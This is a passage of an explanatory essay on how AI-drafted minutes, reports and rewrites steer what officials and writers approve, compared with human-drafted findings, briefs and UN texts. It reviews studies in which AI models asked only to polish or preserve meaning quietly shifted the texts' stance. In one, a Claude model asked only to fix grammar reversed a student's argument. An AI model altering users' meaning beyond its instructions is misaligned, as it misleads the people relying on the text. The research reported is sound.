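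The best-known version of this argument for police reports is *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, by Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a legal scholar who studies policing and technology. Ferguson examines how the software fills factual and legal gaps in an officer's account. He contrasts a narrow view of the report, as a tool for processing a case, with a broader view in which it also holds the officer accountable. An accurate AI draft could work well for processing a case, but it does less to hold officers accountable if they approve an explanation of the stop instead of having to produce one. A review of the article in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, says that the police report "shapes and constrains the narrative" for the lawyers who read it.

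### When a bad draft helps

Defenders of review reasonably reply that people often find out what they think by correcting someone else. A clerk who had no particular view of the library item may read "deferred", feel that it is wrong, and then work out that the committee put off only the final vote, not the project. The resulting minute could be more exact than one the clerk wrote unaided.

Some of Bhat and colleagues' writers reacted in this way. One disliked the assistant's cheerful view of social media and wanted to replace its suggestions with something "much more negative". Another said a suggestion "made me want to push back at it". Some participants in the study of incentives found the AI's draft so poor that they gave up on it early. Experts can also push back deliberately. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer showed in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000) that listing arguments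 against an anchor reduced its influence. This fits Simmons and colleagues' finding that effort helps people who know which way to adjust.

People who think the draft sets the frame can answer that the writers who pushed back were still writing about the assistant's topic. They can also say that people need something to object to before they disagree. A clumsy or slanted draft may provoke a clerk into writing a better account, while a fluent and accurate one leaves the clerk little to argue with. If so, drafts could become more influential as the software improves, even as they contain fewer errors. None of these studies tested that prediction on officials.

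Martin's own example of good judgment gives the defenders some support. In it, a senior partner reads a junior associate's memo and sees the argument it leaves out. Martin fears that lawyers will lose this ability if they always begin with an AI draft. But the partner is also working from someone else's first draft, and Martin treats that as the partner's most valuable work.

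## The case that human-written drafts do the same

Like the senior partner in Martin's example, senior officials have long worked from texts that someone else wrote. Advisers write briefing notes for ministers, clerks write the minutes that committee chairs approve, and lawyers sometimes write the findings that judges sign. If a first draft sets the frame, other people were setting it for these officials long before language models existed.

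People who take this view can accept all the research on anchoring. They object that critics of AI drafting tend to compare an edited AI draft with the work of an official who thinks the matter through independently. In many offices, no such official ever wrote the record. They would instead compare the AI draft with one written by a clerk or adviser, who has habits and loyalties too.

### Judges who sign a party's draft

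Court files are a good place to look for evidence because they often contain both the draft and the version the judge signed. A US judge who decides a case without a jury must set out findings of fact, and a busy judge may ask one side's lawyers to draft them.

The leading ruling on this practice is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985). Anderson, a schoolteacher, applied to run recreation services for a city in North Carolina. The city hired a 24-year-old man instead, and she sued for sex discrimination. After a two-day trial, the judge wrote a short memorandum in Anderson's favour and asked her lawyer to expand it into detailed findings. The city objected to the lawyer's draft at length. The judge then issued findings that differed considerably from the draft in organisation and content.

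An appeals court thought this way of writing a ruling justified close scrutiny, and it overturned the ruling. The U.S. Supreme Court restored it. The justices criticised judges who copy a winning party's findings word for word, and they warned that lawyers who know they have won may exaggerate. But they held that even copied findings are "those of the court", and that an appeals court may overturn them only if they are clearly wrong. In Anderson's case they saw no reason to doubt that the conclusions were the judge's own, because the judge had set the framework first, heard the other side and changed the draft.

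The courts also framed the job differently. The trial judge thought it meant running a broad programme for residents of all ages, which made Anderson, with her varied background, the better candidate. The appeals judges read the same record and thought the job was mainly about athletics, which favoured the man, who had a degree in physical education. The Supreme Court found both readings plausible, so the trial judge's stood. Once a plausible account is in the record, later reviewers have little power to replace it with another.

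Many judges have done much less than the one in Anderson's case. In *The Problem of "Rubber-Stamping" in State Capital Habeas Proceedings*, Steiker, Marcus and Posel examined cases in Harris County, Texas, in which people sentenced to death challenged their convictions or sentences. A typical claim is that the trial lawyer failed to investigate the case properly. The judge has to settle the disputed facts, and Texas law requires both sides to submit proposed findings.

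The researchers had complete records for 191 contested sets of findings, in which prosecutors had proposed 21,275 findings and conclusions. Judges adopted 20,261 of them (95%) word for word. In 183 of the 191 sets they adopted every one, and in 167 they signed the prosecutors' document without changing the heading, which still labelled it as the state's proposal. One judge added a note to the signed findings, "I think I've previously signed this." Another signed 13 days before the deadline, when the prisoner's lawyers had not yet submitted their own version. A third signed six days before the prosecutors filed their draft with the court.

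Texas's highest criminal court usually adopts these findings, and federal judges must defer to them, so a prosecutor's account of the facts can stand through all of a prisoner's later appeals.

Steiker and colleagues studied death-penalty cases only in Harris County, so their figures are weak evidence about US judges in general. A brief by NACDL, an association of criminal defence lawyers, claimed that judges in Alabama's death-penalty cases typically copy prosecutors' drafts too, but the brief was written to win an argument. The Harris County judges may also have agreed with the prosecutors before reading their drafts, since nobody knows what the judges would have written alone. Still, close editing seems unlikely, because the prisoner's lawyers were supposed to give the judge a second account of the same facts, and in nearly every case the judge signed the prosecutors' account in full.

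Careful correction can come too late to help much. *Can a judge reverse a finding made by the successful litigant*, by the legal research company Alexi, quotes a 1986 ruling on findings that one party had drafted. The appeals judges accepted that a "very able" trial judge had scrutinised and corrected the draft, but noted that this happened almost three years after the judge heard the case.

### Borrowed sentences in Supreme Court opinions

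US Supreme Court opinions are drafted inside the court, but the justices read briefs (written arguments) from both sides and the rulings of the lower courts. Calvin, Collins and Corley (2009), in *Lower Court Influence on U.S. Supreme Court Opinion Content*, measured how much of this material ends up in the final text. They ran 128 majority opinions from the 2002 to 2004 terms through plagiarism-detection software, which looked for shared phrases of at least six words and allowed for light editing.

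On average, an opinion shared 4.32% of its text with any one lower-court ruling in the same case, and a case had 2.7 such rulings. Corley had earlier used the same method on briefs and found that opinions shared an average of 10.7% of their text with the brief of the party bringing the appeal and 9.4% with the opposing party's. So the justices drew on both sides almost equally, which is very different from the pattern in Harris County.

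Some opinions borrow much more than the average. *How Much Do Supreme Court Opinions Borrow from the Briefs?*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reports that Justice O'Connor once used 41% of a party's brief in an opinion. According to the post, Corley found more borrowing when the brief was of high quality, when its politics matched the justice's, and when the case was not front-page news. *Lower Court Influence on High Courts* reports that UK Supreme Court justices also borrow language extensively from the Court of Appeal.

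Adam Feldman, who ran a similar comparison on almost 10,000 briefs from 1946 to 2014, thinks justices take more than wording from them. He told The New York Times that justices seemed to use briefs as a template and were "taking at face value ways of framing opinions that are not their own". The overlap figures aren't enough to establish this. A justice may quote a lower court to disagree with it, and the software counts the quotation as a match. Justices who borrow more from briefs they agree with may be picking the best available wording for a view they already hold. Calvin and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that shared language doesn't prove causation, because nobody can know how the opinion would have read if the lower court had written something different.

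### Secretaries and penholders

The secretary of a cabinet or committee has to reduce hours of argument to a page or two. The US Federal Reserve is an example of how much this can leave out. For more than 30 years, its staff have taped the meetings of the committee that sets interest rates so they can write the minutes, according to the economics site VoxEU. The Federal Reserve publishes full transcripts about five years later, according to its *What are the Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee?*

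Apel, Blix Grimaldi and Hull (2019), in *How Much Information Do Monetary Policy Committees Disclose?*, compared the Fed's transcripts with its minutes. They scored how strongly the committee and its chair leaned towards higher interest rates, and how far the members agreed with one another. The transcripts were more informative than the minutes, and stronger agreement among members typically came before a rise in rates. A reader of the library minutes would also want to know how united the committee was, which neither "agreed to proceed" nor "deferred" makes clear. The study shows that a careful human secretariat with a recording to hand still leaves out things that matter. It doesn't show that the Fed's staff slanted anything, since any short record loses information.

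Diplomats argue openly about drafting power. In the UN Security Council, a "penholder" is the member that drafts the Council's texts on a subject and leads the negotiations over them. France, the UK and the US hold the pen on most subjects, alone or with a partner, according to Security Council Report's *The Security Council and the Power of the Pen* (2026).

Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, describes the typical process. The penholder may first show an early version of a text to the other permanent members. It then circulates a draft to all 15 members, who go through it line by line, often at the penholder's offices. The revised draft goes through a silence procedure, in which it stands unless somebody objects before a deadline. The Council usually votes within a day of the final version. The process often takes two to three weeks, and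 the penholder largely controls the pace. Some penholders consider long negotiations a disadvantage because they give other members time to raise awkward issues.

A drafter's omissions can survive into the final text. In February 2025 the US alone drafted a UN Security Council resolution calling for a swift end to the war between Russia and Ukraine. The draft did not mention Russia's full-scale invasion or reaffirm the Council's commitment to Ukraine's territorial integrity. The five European members objected to both omissions and abstained, and the resolution passed with ten votes.

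A rival draft can change the final text. In 2011, soon after Syria's civil war began, the US and Russia each circulated a draft renewing the mandate of the UN force that monitors the ceasefire between Israel and Syria. The American draft referred at length to the political situation in Syria, while the Russian one kept to the technical language of earlier renewals. The merged version mentioned events in the area where the force operated but left out the demonstrations against the Syrian government. Probably neither country would have produced that compromise alone.

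These cases are about power more than psychology. The Europeans knew what was missing from the Ukraine text but could not put it back, whereas a clerk editing AI minutes can change any word but may not notice what is missing. Governments compete for the pen, which is good evidence that they believe the first draft matters. In 2023 Mali formally rejected France as the penholder on Malian affairs. According to a 2026 United Nations transcript, Nigeria asked the Council to share the pen with its elected African members by default on African subjects and to publish a yearly account of who holds it.

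### Where the comparison holds

The view fits some officials better than others. A committee chair who used to approve the clerk's minutes and now approves the software's has exchanged one outside drafter for another. But the clerk used to write those minutes, and many police officers who use Draft One used to write their own reports. For them, the software has replaced their own first drafts, so the right comparison is with what they would have written unaided.

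Human drafters also usually have an interest in what the draft says. Prosecutors want the sentence to stand, penholders have their own foreign policies, and a clerk may want to please the chair. A language model has no case to win or chair to please, which is an advantage over the drafters in Harris County. But the people who write its instructions can still bring in their own interests. Fox's question to ChatGPT about DEI, for example, largely determined what kind of reasons it would give.

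A model's lack of a stake is also a drawback. When a clerk slants the minutes year after year, councillors learn to read them with care. They can also ask the clerk to explain the wording. If an objector complains that "agreed to proceed" is too strong, the clerk might say that the chair looked round the table and took the silence as consent. A model will give a reason too if someone asks, but the reason will be new text that may have nothing to do with how the wording came about.

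Timing is another difference. In Anderson's case the judge had ruled and written down the main reasons before the lawyer drafted anything, and the justices relied on that. AI minutes can arrive before the clerk has made a note. Some human drafts reach people just as early. Harris County judges, for example, signed long sets of findings on the day prosecutors filed them. But a human minute-taker usually needs hours or days, which gives the chair at least a chance to form a separate view.

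AI drafting software has the advantage that it usually produces a transcript, so a councillor who disputes the minute can look up what people said. Most small committees have never had recordings like those the Federal Reserve's staff work from. Transcripts are an imperfect check, though, and the Fed warns that errors remain in its older ones, which staff made only to help them write the minutes.

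Critics worry most about the difference in scale. Clerks have different habits, but a few models may soon draft for hundreds of institutions. Imagine 100 councils that each discuss an item like the library move, where "agreed to proceed" and "deferred" are equally fair. Suppose each council has its own clerk, half the clerks write "agreed" and half write "deferred", and chairs reverse the wording one time in ten. Then 45 of the 50 "agreed" drafts survive and 5 of the "deferred" drafts become "agreed", so 50 councils record an agreement.

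Now suppose all 100 councils use the same model, which writes "agreed" for 80 of them. The chairs still reverse one draft in ten, so 72 of the 80 "agreed" drafts survive and 2 of the 20 "deferred" drafts switch, which makes 74. Every minute is still defensible, but a national count of library decisions would show nearly 50% more in favour than before. The numbers are invented, and the effect depends on the model leaning one way. Using several companies' models would help only if their leanings differed, and there is some evidence that different models distort texts in the same direction.

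Drafting is also concentrated in the Security Council, where three countries write most of the texts. But its members know which country is drafting, and they complain about the arrangement and write rival drafts. A resident who reads the library minutes probably doesn't know which model drafted them, or that the neighbouring council uses the same one.

### What to measure

If human drafts have always steered institutions, the important measure is the difference between the effects of human and AI drafts. To measure it, researchers could ask officials who attended the same meeting to produce the minutes in different ways, with some writing alone, some correcting a colleague's draft, and some correcting an AI draft.

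Suppose two officials who both write alone differ on 15 of 100 points of framing. Minutes edited from a colleague's draft differ from unaided ones on 20 points, and minutes edited from an AI draft differ on 30. Switching to AI drafts then adds 10 differences for a chair who has always relied on a clerk, and 15 for a clerk who used to write alone. A study can measure only the clerk's increase unless it includes a group that corrects a colleague's draft. Researchers would also need to record the direction of the differences, because the imaginary chairs in the 100 councils changed human and AI drafts equally often but ended up with very different totals.

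We can't get these numbers from the history of human drafting, because nobody knows what findings the Harris County judges would have written alone, or what opinions the justices would have written without the briefs. The claim that drafts have always steered institutions is plausible, but researchers have measured it about as poorly as the claim about AI.

Even a good comparison of AI and human drafts would not settle whether the human practice is an acceptable standard. Appeals judges, defence lawyers and elected members of the Security Council have objected for years to the way other people's drafts become official texts. Software that steered the record no more than a Harris County prosecutor did would pass the comparison, but a prisoner on death row would have good reason to object to both the software's draft and the prosecutor's.

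## Whether an edited AI draft matches what its editor would have written

Researchers can have people write their own version of a document as well as edit an AI draft, then compare the two. They can't make this comparison from the history of human drafting. Often they instead measure how much of the AI draft remains after editing, which is easier.

The share of an AI draft that an editor keeps doesn't show whether the edited text matches what the editor would have written. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a study of hospital clinicians, reports that those who used an AI-drafted reply kept 86% of it. That figure excludes clinicians who kept a tenth of the draft or less, including those who threw it away. Even a figure for all clinicians would be weak evidence, because a doctor who keeps "Take the tablets with food" may have been about to type the same thing.

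Heavy editing doesn't prove that the editor would have written the same thing without the AI draft. Suppose a clerk changes the draft's "deferred after two members objected over transport" to "The committee put the library item off because two people asked about buses." Almost none of the wording survives, but the explanation for the delay is still the two members' concerns about transport. A writer whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed described such edits as "the same ideas, but just written differently."

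### Two ways to test it

In an unaided-version test, the same person writes a text alone and edits an AI draft on the same subject. Readers who don't know which is which then describe both. The two texts will always differ a little, but random differences should roughly cancel out over hundreds of writers. If readers consistently find the edited drafts firmer, for example, the software is the likely cause.

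Participants have to write their own version before they edit the AI draft, because once they have read the draft they can't write an unaided one. Writing first gives them a view of the subject before they see the draft, which many officials won't have, so the test may understate the draft's effect on officials. It could also overstate the effect, since someone who has just written a hundred words on a subject may not feel like working on another hundred.

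In the two-draft design, researchers prepare two opposed drafts about one event, give each editor one at random, and compare the finished texts. The design doesn't require anyone to write unaided. If editors impose their own account, the finished texts will be similar whichever draft they started from. Any sizeable gap must come from the drafts, because they were assigned at random. The design repeats the wheel-of-fortune experiment with texts in place of numbers, and researchers can calculate the anchoring index once readers have scored the texts.

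Suppose 200 clerks watch a recording of the library meeting. Half of them edit the "agreed to proceed" draft and half edit the "deferred" draft. Readers rate how settled the move sounds on a scale from 0 to 100, and give the unedited drafts 80 and 20. After editing, the median scores are 68 and 38:

(68 − 38) / (80 − 20) = 30 / 60 = 0.5

If half the difference between two drafts remained after editing, the index would be 0.5, close to the figure for numerical estimates. *Fooling with facts* (2019) reports a mean index of 0.49 for Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions and 0.61 for its own online experiment, which had 13,000 predictions. The online figure is probably higher because the hints usually contained real information about the answer. Drafts made from a recording are informative too, so a high index would show that clerks depend on the draft, but not that they are wrong to do so.

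Now suppose another 100 clerks write the minute unaided, and their median score is 45. Clerks who edit the "agreed" draft have a median of 68, which is 23 of the 35 points from the unaided median to the draft's own score, or 66% of the way. Clerks who edit the "deferred" draft have a median of 38, which is 7 of 25 points, or 28%. In this example, clerks resist the "deferred" draft much better than the "agreed" one, a difference that the single figure of 0.5 does not show.

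The unaided group also shows any slant that the two drafts share. If both drafts made the meeting sound calmer than any clerk would have, comparing the two edited groups would not reveal it.

### Writing first, then editing

The largest test that compares against an unaided version is in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026). The main study had 1,501 writers, matched to the UK census on age, gender and race. Each writer got three political propositions at random from a pool of 100, which included the proposition that the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory for everyone eligible.

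For each proposition, the writer rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons, and then wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. The researchers gave either the rating, the reasons or the paragraph to a 2025 version of Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT, which wrote its own paragraph. The writer had to edit the model's paragraph "until you feel that it reflects your opinion". Finally, the writer chose whether they would rather use their own paragraph or the edited one to explain their opinion to someone.

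Writers edited the AI paragraph only 23% of the time, and most of the edits were tiny. They preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 63.0% of the 4,503 cases, preferred their own in 15.7%, and had no preference in the rest. They were probably not just saving effort, because they had already written their own.

Another 10,017 people then rated the paragraphs on 29 qualities, with about ten readers for each paragraph. Nobody told them that AI might be involved. The two texts gave them different impressions of the same writer. The table shows some of the average shifts, in points on 0-to-100 scales.

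| How the text or writer came across | Shift with AI |
| --- | --- |
| Informative | +23.4 |
| Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Clear | +9.5 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Extreme in their political opinion | +4.5 |
| Open to changing their views | −0.8 |
| Disgusted | −3.5 |
| Angry | −3.7 |

Readers also thought the writers were better educated and better paid. These averages exclude cases where the writer preferred their own paragraph, since that writer would presumably have used it, but the results held when the researchers included those cases.

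With AI, the tenth of writers whose own paragraphs sounded least confident gained 18.3 points of apparent confidence, while the tenth whose paragraphs sounded most confident gained 2.6. This made the writers come across as more alike.

All three models produced a statistically significant shift in the same direction on 18 of the 20 qualities that readers rated from 0 to 100, and no two models produced significant shifts in opposite directions on any quality. The average shift was 8.8 points for Claude, 8.7 for DeepSeek and 8.6 for ChatGPT. Newer models may behave differently.

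### Whether the AI paragraph was the truer one

When writers chose the AI paragraph over their own, they said 52.1% of the time that it reflected their opinion better. That is about a third of all cases, and it supports a quite different reading of the study. Many people find writing hard, so someone who is certain that rail fares are too high may still write a hesitant, muddled paragraph about it. If the AI version sounds certain, it gives readers a better idea of what this person thinks than the unaided version, which misled them. The large gains among writers who sounded least confident fit this account well.

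Röttger and colleagues had writers and readers answer some of the same questions about the writer, including how confident the writer was. On the whole, readers' impressions matched the writers' own answers less closely when the writer had used AI, though the AI paragraphs may have expressed some people's opinions better. People's reports about themselves aren't perfect, but they are a better guide to what the writers thought than a preference between two finished texts.

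The writers had also said which changes they would accept from an AI assistant. They were happy to seem clearer and more informative but mostly did not want to seem more extreme, rating that 35 out of 100 for acceptability on average. They then approved paragraphs that made them seem more extreme. In a follow-up study, pop-up warnings about such shifts didn't lead writers to edit more often.

One explanation is that writers can't easily judge how a paragraph will strike someone else, because they read it knowing what they meant. A writer who has doubts about compulsory vaccination can read a firm paragraph in favour of it and mentally supply those doubts, but a stranger sees only the words. Similarly, the clerk who approves "agreed to proceed" remembers the chair's caution, which the resident never heard.

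A 23% editing rate among paid online participants is probably weak evidence of how often professionals edit. Röttger and colleagues accept that people with more at stake may read more carefully and edit more.

### Trust and persuasion

Two further experiments tested whether readers act differently on the AI-assisted paragraphs. In the first, 802 readers played a game that economists use to measure trust, in which each reader could give any part of 20 pence to a paragraph's author. The researchers told readers that the author would receive three times whatever they gave and could send some back, but in fact paid every reader at a fixed rate. Readers gave an average of 1.56 pence more when the paragraph was AI-assisted.

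In the other, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved their ratings 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than the human-written ones did.

Both experiments used pairs of paragraphs by the same writer. In half the pairs, AI had changed readers' impressions very little, and in the other half it had changed them a lot. When the change was large, readers gave AI-assisted authors 2.49 pence more and their views moved 2.87 points further, but when it was small, they gave only 0.58 pence more and were no more persuaded. Röttger and colleagues take this as a sign that the distortion itself produces the trust and the persuasion.

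The AI changed impressions most where the person's own writing was weak, so the pairs with large changes probably contain many poor human paragraphs. Part of the effect may arise because almost any competent text would beat those paragraphs. This would still be a problem, because readers gave people more credit than their own words had earned. If minutes work the same way, residents will trust a smooth account of the library meeting more than a clumsy one by a clerk who understood the meeting better.

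### Post-editing, from translation to wedding vows

Translators worked with machine drafts long before officials did. Researchers have studied post-editing, the revision of machine-written text into a final version, since at least the 1990s, mainly as a way to make translation faster and better. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), which is about people who write spoken descriptions of videos for blind viewers, notes that good machine output reduced translators' work, but poor output sometimes took more effort to fix than translating from scratch.

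Translation is an easier case than minutes in one respect, because the translator can check the draft against the original text sentence by sentence. A clerk can check minutes against a recording in a similar way, but no sentence in the recording corresponds to "agreed to proceed".

Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, tested whether people can edit a machine's text until it sounds like them. They chose tasks where this matters to the writer, such as wedding vows and letters of apology. The 81 participants wrote some texts alone. For others, they supplied the details, received a draft from an OpenAI model, and edited it for at least two minutes. The researchers then measured how similar the texts were in style, using software built to recognise who wrote a text.

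Editing moved the AI drafts towards each participant's own style. One participant added language from a traditional Church of England eulogy, and others made small swaps such as "comfortable" for "cozy". But the edited texts were still closer in style to AI writing than to the participants' unaided writing, and different people's edited texts were more alike than their unaided ones.

The participants didn't notice this gap. On average they thought their edited texts represented their style as well as the ones they had written alone, and 58 of the 81 said they would rather edit a draft than write unaided in future. The software may pick up features of style that people don't care about. The study's design also makes the gap look larger than it is, because the edited and unaided texts came from different tasks, so the researchers might have been comparing someone's wedding vows with their letter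 of apology.

### Asking software only to tidy up

Röttger and colleagues found that writing the text first and using AI only to polish it reduces the problem but does not remove it. The average shift in readers' impressions was 10.5 points when the model received only a number for the writer's opinion, 10.2 when it had the reasons, 6.0 when it was told to improve the writer's full paragraph, and 4.8 when it was told to rewrite that paragraph.

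Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, studied AI polishing using 86 student essays on self-driving cars from 2021. Each student had written a draft, received comments from an expert, and revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three AI models and compared the results with the students' revisions. The comparison is unusually clean because ChatGPT did not yet exist in 2021, so AI can't have influenced the students' revisions.

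The students made small changes that took their essays in many different directions. The models made larger changes that moved the essays in the same direction, generally towards support for self-driving cars, even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections. One student had written that the perks did not outweigh the cons and that America was perhaps not ready. A Claude model, asked to fix the grammar, removed "perhaps" and added "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages". It also reversed the student's reason, so that the drawbacks no longer outweighed the benefits.

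No person reviewed these revisions, so they show what might reach an editor but not whether the editor would catch it. The student would surely have noticed that the reason now supported the opposite conclusion, but the missing "perhaps" is harder to spot.

The same paper describes an experiment in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, with access to a chatbot assigned at random. Heavy users of the chatbot were 68.9% more likely than people without access to write an essay that took neither side. For example, if 20 in 100 essays were neutral without AI, about 34 would be neutral with heavy use.

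But participants chose how heavily to use the chatbot. Of the 55 with access, 27 had it write much of the essay, and the other 28 used it for information or advice, or not at all. The lighter users' essays resembled those of people without a chatbot. People with no firm opinion about money may have handed over more of the work. Unlike the people who edited wedding vows, heavy users noticed a loss. They rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice, though they were just as satisfied with them.

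AI made Röttger's writers sound more extreme and Abdulhai's sound more neutral, probably because the model was given different things to work with. Röttger and colleagues gave it the writer's position, and it stated that position more firmly. Many of Abdulhai's heavy users seem to have given it an open question, and it presented both sides. If so, the slant of a draft depends partly on what the official supplies, and a short note saying "library move, generally in favour" could produce a draft that supports the move much more firmly.

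Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, analysed more than 880,000 texts and concluded, unlike some other researchers, that AI rewriting keeps the core content while making people's styles more alike. Variation in the complexity of the writing fell by 21% to 50%. This finding doesn't rule out a small slant, since a polished minute could still cover the same library, community centre and buses but sound slightly more like an approval.

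### Small shifts that go the same way

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) looked directly for such slants in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. The team, from the Hasso Plattner Institute in Germany and the University of Oxford, asked nine AI models to turn social media posts and short arguments about 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control and nuclear energy, into improved posts. They explicitly told the models to preserve the original voice and meaning. Software then scored how far each text was for or against the topic.

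For one Google model, the scores still shifted on every topic, towards "in favour" on all but atheism. The other models showed broadly similar patterns, though on a few topics the shift was too small to be sure of. A model's answers to direct questions are only a rough guide to its slant. The models gave favourable answers about atheism when asked directly, but made posts on the subject less favourable.

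No person checked these posts either. The researchers discarded any rewrite that reversed the original position, because a user would be unlikely to publish it. This in effect assumes that an editor would notice a reversal but no smaller change. The results were much the same when they kept those rewrites in.

They also worked out what happens if people read one another's rewritten posts and adjust their opinions. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the average opinion on a topic starts at 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. Everyone gives 30% weight to their original opinion and 70% to what they read from others, and the software moves each text a fifth of the way towards 50. Rewriting everyone's first post shifts the average post by 2 points. People then read the shifted posts, adjust their opinions and write again, and the software shifts the new posts too. The average opinion settles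 about 3.2 points above where it started. In simulations on part of the real Twitter network, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the initial one.

These results are calculated from a model of opinion, and real people may be more stubborn than the model assumes. But the mechanism can occur wherever people form their views partly from one another's AI-edited texts, as colleagues who share a case file may also do.

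### Editors who start from different drafts

A few studies come close to the two-draft design, though none used opposed drafts. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) analysed keystroke recordings of people editing abstracts of research papers. Each of 45 computer science papers had its original human abstract and an AI-written one with the same content, and editors were randomly given one or the other. This is the experiment behind *Accepted with Minor Revisions*. Edits to the AI abstracts were smaller than edits to the human ones by about 63 characters.

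Da Silva and colleagues found that before editing, the AI abstracts had better sentences, while the human ones held together better as a whole. Both differences remained after an average of about 300 edits per abstract. People mostly repaired the parts that were weak to begin with, and a passage's initial quality predicted its improvement far better than whether AI had written it. This fits the idea that editors stop once the wording is acceptable.

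The experiment gives only limited support to the view that the draft determines how the edited text frames its subject. Da Silva and colleagues measured "framing", but the measure covers only where a text places its context and claims, and it was not among the differences they found. The editors were also trying to satisfy reviewers who checked that the abstract still matched the original, so they had good reason to stay close to it.

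Hospital records offer a cruder comparison. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* looked at summaries of 100 hospital stays, some drafted by AI and some by doctors. The AI summaries averaged 282 words before editing and 237 after, while the doctors' averaged 226 before and 207 after. The gap fell from 56 words to 30, so about 54% of it remained, which is roughly the index from the invented clerks.

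*The effect of using a large language model*, an earlier study of doctors' replies to patients' messages, compared edited AI drafts with replies written without AI. The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, the AI drafts 169, and the edited drafts 160, so editing removed only 9 of the 135 extra words. Length doesn't measure framing, and a patient might well prefer the longer reply, but the edited replies were much longer than the ones the doctors would have sent on their own.

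### From opinions to minutes

Most of this evidence concerns opinions, and only the writer can tell whether a paragraph overstates their opinion. But any of the seven members at the library meeting can object to the minute, which should make clerks more careful than Röttger's volunteers.

In Röttger's study, richer input also meant smaller shifts, and a model that drafts minutes has a transcript of the whole meeting, far more than a rating or a few reasons. But the shifts were smallest when the model rewrote a paragraph at the same length, which left it few choices. Minutes reduce two hours of talk to a page, so a person or a model has to decide what to leave out.

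Loss of personal style hardly matters in minutes, and a council may be glad if they all sound the same. The shifts in confidence and emotion are a bigger concern. A model that makes people sound surer of their views might also make a committee sound surer of its decision, and write "agreed to proceed" more often than the discussion justified. The drop in anger might also carry over to minutes, so that two members' annoyance is recorded only as "concerns about transport". Nobody tested either guess on minutes in these experiments.

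The nearest evidence from a working institution comes from peer review, in which scientists assess one another's papers. Abdulhai and colleagues examined reviews for a large machine learning conference in 2026, where detection software had classed 21% of the reviews as AI-generated. They compared reviews of about 9,000 papers that each had one human review and one AI review. Scores in the AI reviews were about a point higher. The AI reviews also focused less on whether a paper was clear and significant, and more on whether others could reproduce the work.

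These reviewers had a reputation to protect because senior colleagues could see their names, and the conference had banned AI-generated reviews. Still, the comparison doesn't show what the same reviewers would have written unaided. Different people wrote the two reviews of each paper, the detection software makes some mistakes, and nobody knows how much the reviewers edited. Those who let a chatbot write the review may have already cared less about the paper, and might have been just as generous without the chatbot.

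## How much officials change AI drafts, and which flaws they catch

In a few workplaces, reporters and researchers have obtained both the AI drafts and the texts people approved, whereas nobody had both for the conference's peer reviews. Some people changed almost nothing, while others rewrote most of the draft.

### A city manager's 1,974 chats

The fullest record comes from Kingsland, the Georgia city whose data centre ordinance began as a ChatGPT draft. Steven Hsieh, who investigated the city for Transformer, sent more than 150 public records requests to more than 120 local governments, asking for the chatbot sessions behind their laws. Some refused, many are still searching, and a handful sent screenshots. Lee Spell, Kingsland's city manager, released the full history of a free ChatGPT account, with 1,974 sessions between November 2023 and September 2026.

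Kingsland adopted some of ChatGPT's texts almost unchanged. According to AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026), which summarises Hsieh's findings, ChatGPT produced a policy under Title VI, the US law against discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, from one prompt. The city passed it four days later with only the contact details changed. ChatGPT wrote a policy on pregnant workers in about 15 seconds.

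Rules on backflow, which happens when used water runs back into the public supply, came about in a similar way. Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026) describes how ChatGPT offered to turn a draft into a full ordinance, add a resolution on fees and write a guide for staff. Spell answered "yes" each time, and two weeks later the city approved the package almost unchanged.

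Spell told Hsieh that a person reviews every ordinance, and that the city will use ChatGPT's text as written if it meets the city's needs and doesn't require editing. This is reasonable for some documents, such as anti-discrimination policies, which are mostly standard language that a lawyer might have supplied in much the same form. Some of Spell's chat sessions lasted only three minutes, but that doesn't show how long Spell spent reading the text afterwards. An unedited draft doesn't show whether an official read it closely and found nothing to fix, or never read it.

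The mistakes left in the adopted texts are better evidence of how carefully officials reviewed them. The data centre ordinance restricted facilities of more than 100,000 square feet to light industrial and "heavy industrial" zones, but Kingsland has no heavy industrial zone. The backflow package included a $25 annual registration fee, which the city's water superintendent told Hsieh should have been a one-time charge. *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* (Downing, 2026) reported that the superintendent did not recognise another of the fees. Officials could have found these mistakes before the city approved the texts by checking the zoning code or asking the superintendent.

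Kingsland looked at the data centre ordinance again only after the council had passed it. The council had held no public hearing, which Georgia law requires before zoning decisions, though Spell maintains that this decision may not have needed one. Spell learned of the problem in April from Emily Floore of St. Marys Riverkeeper, a local environmental group. By then a businessman had asked the city to rezone nearly 700 acres for an industrial park that could include data centres.

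In May the city announced that staff had reviewed the ordinance and that it needed more work, including on how it fitted the zoning rules. News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026) reported that Spell apologised for an "unintentional procedural oversight" and that the city proposed suspending the ordinance for 90 days. The council later rescinded the ordinance, according to Downing.

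One small city is weak evidence about local governments elsewhere. Spell often does work that a larger city would give to a lawyer or communications officer, and also released chats that other officials withheld. Mila Gascó-Hernández, who studies local governments' use of AI at the University at Albany, told Hsieh that she sees public employees use AI output without "reading it, reviewing it, adapting it to their local context", though this is an expert's impression rather than a count.

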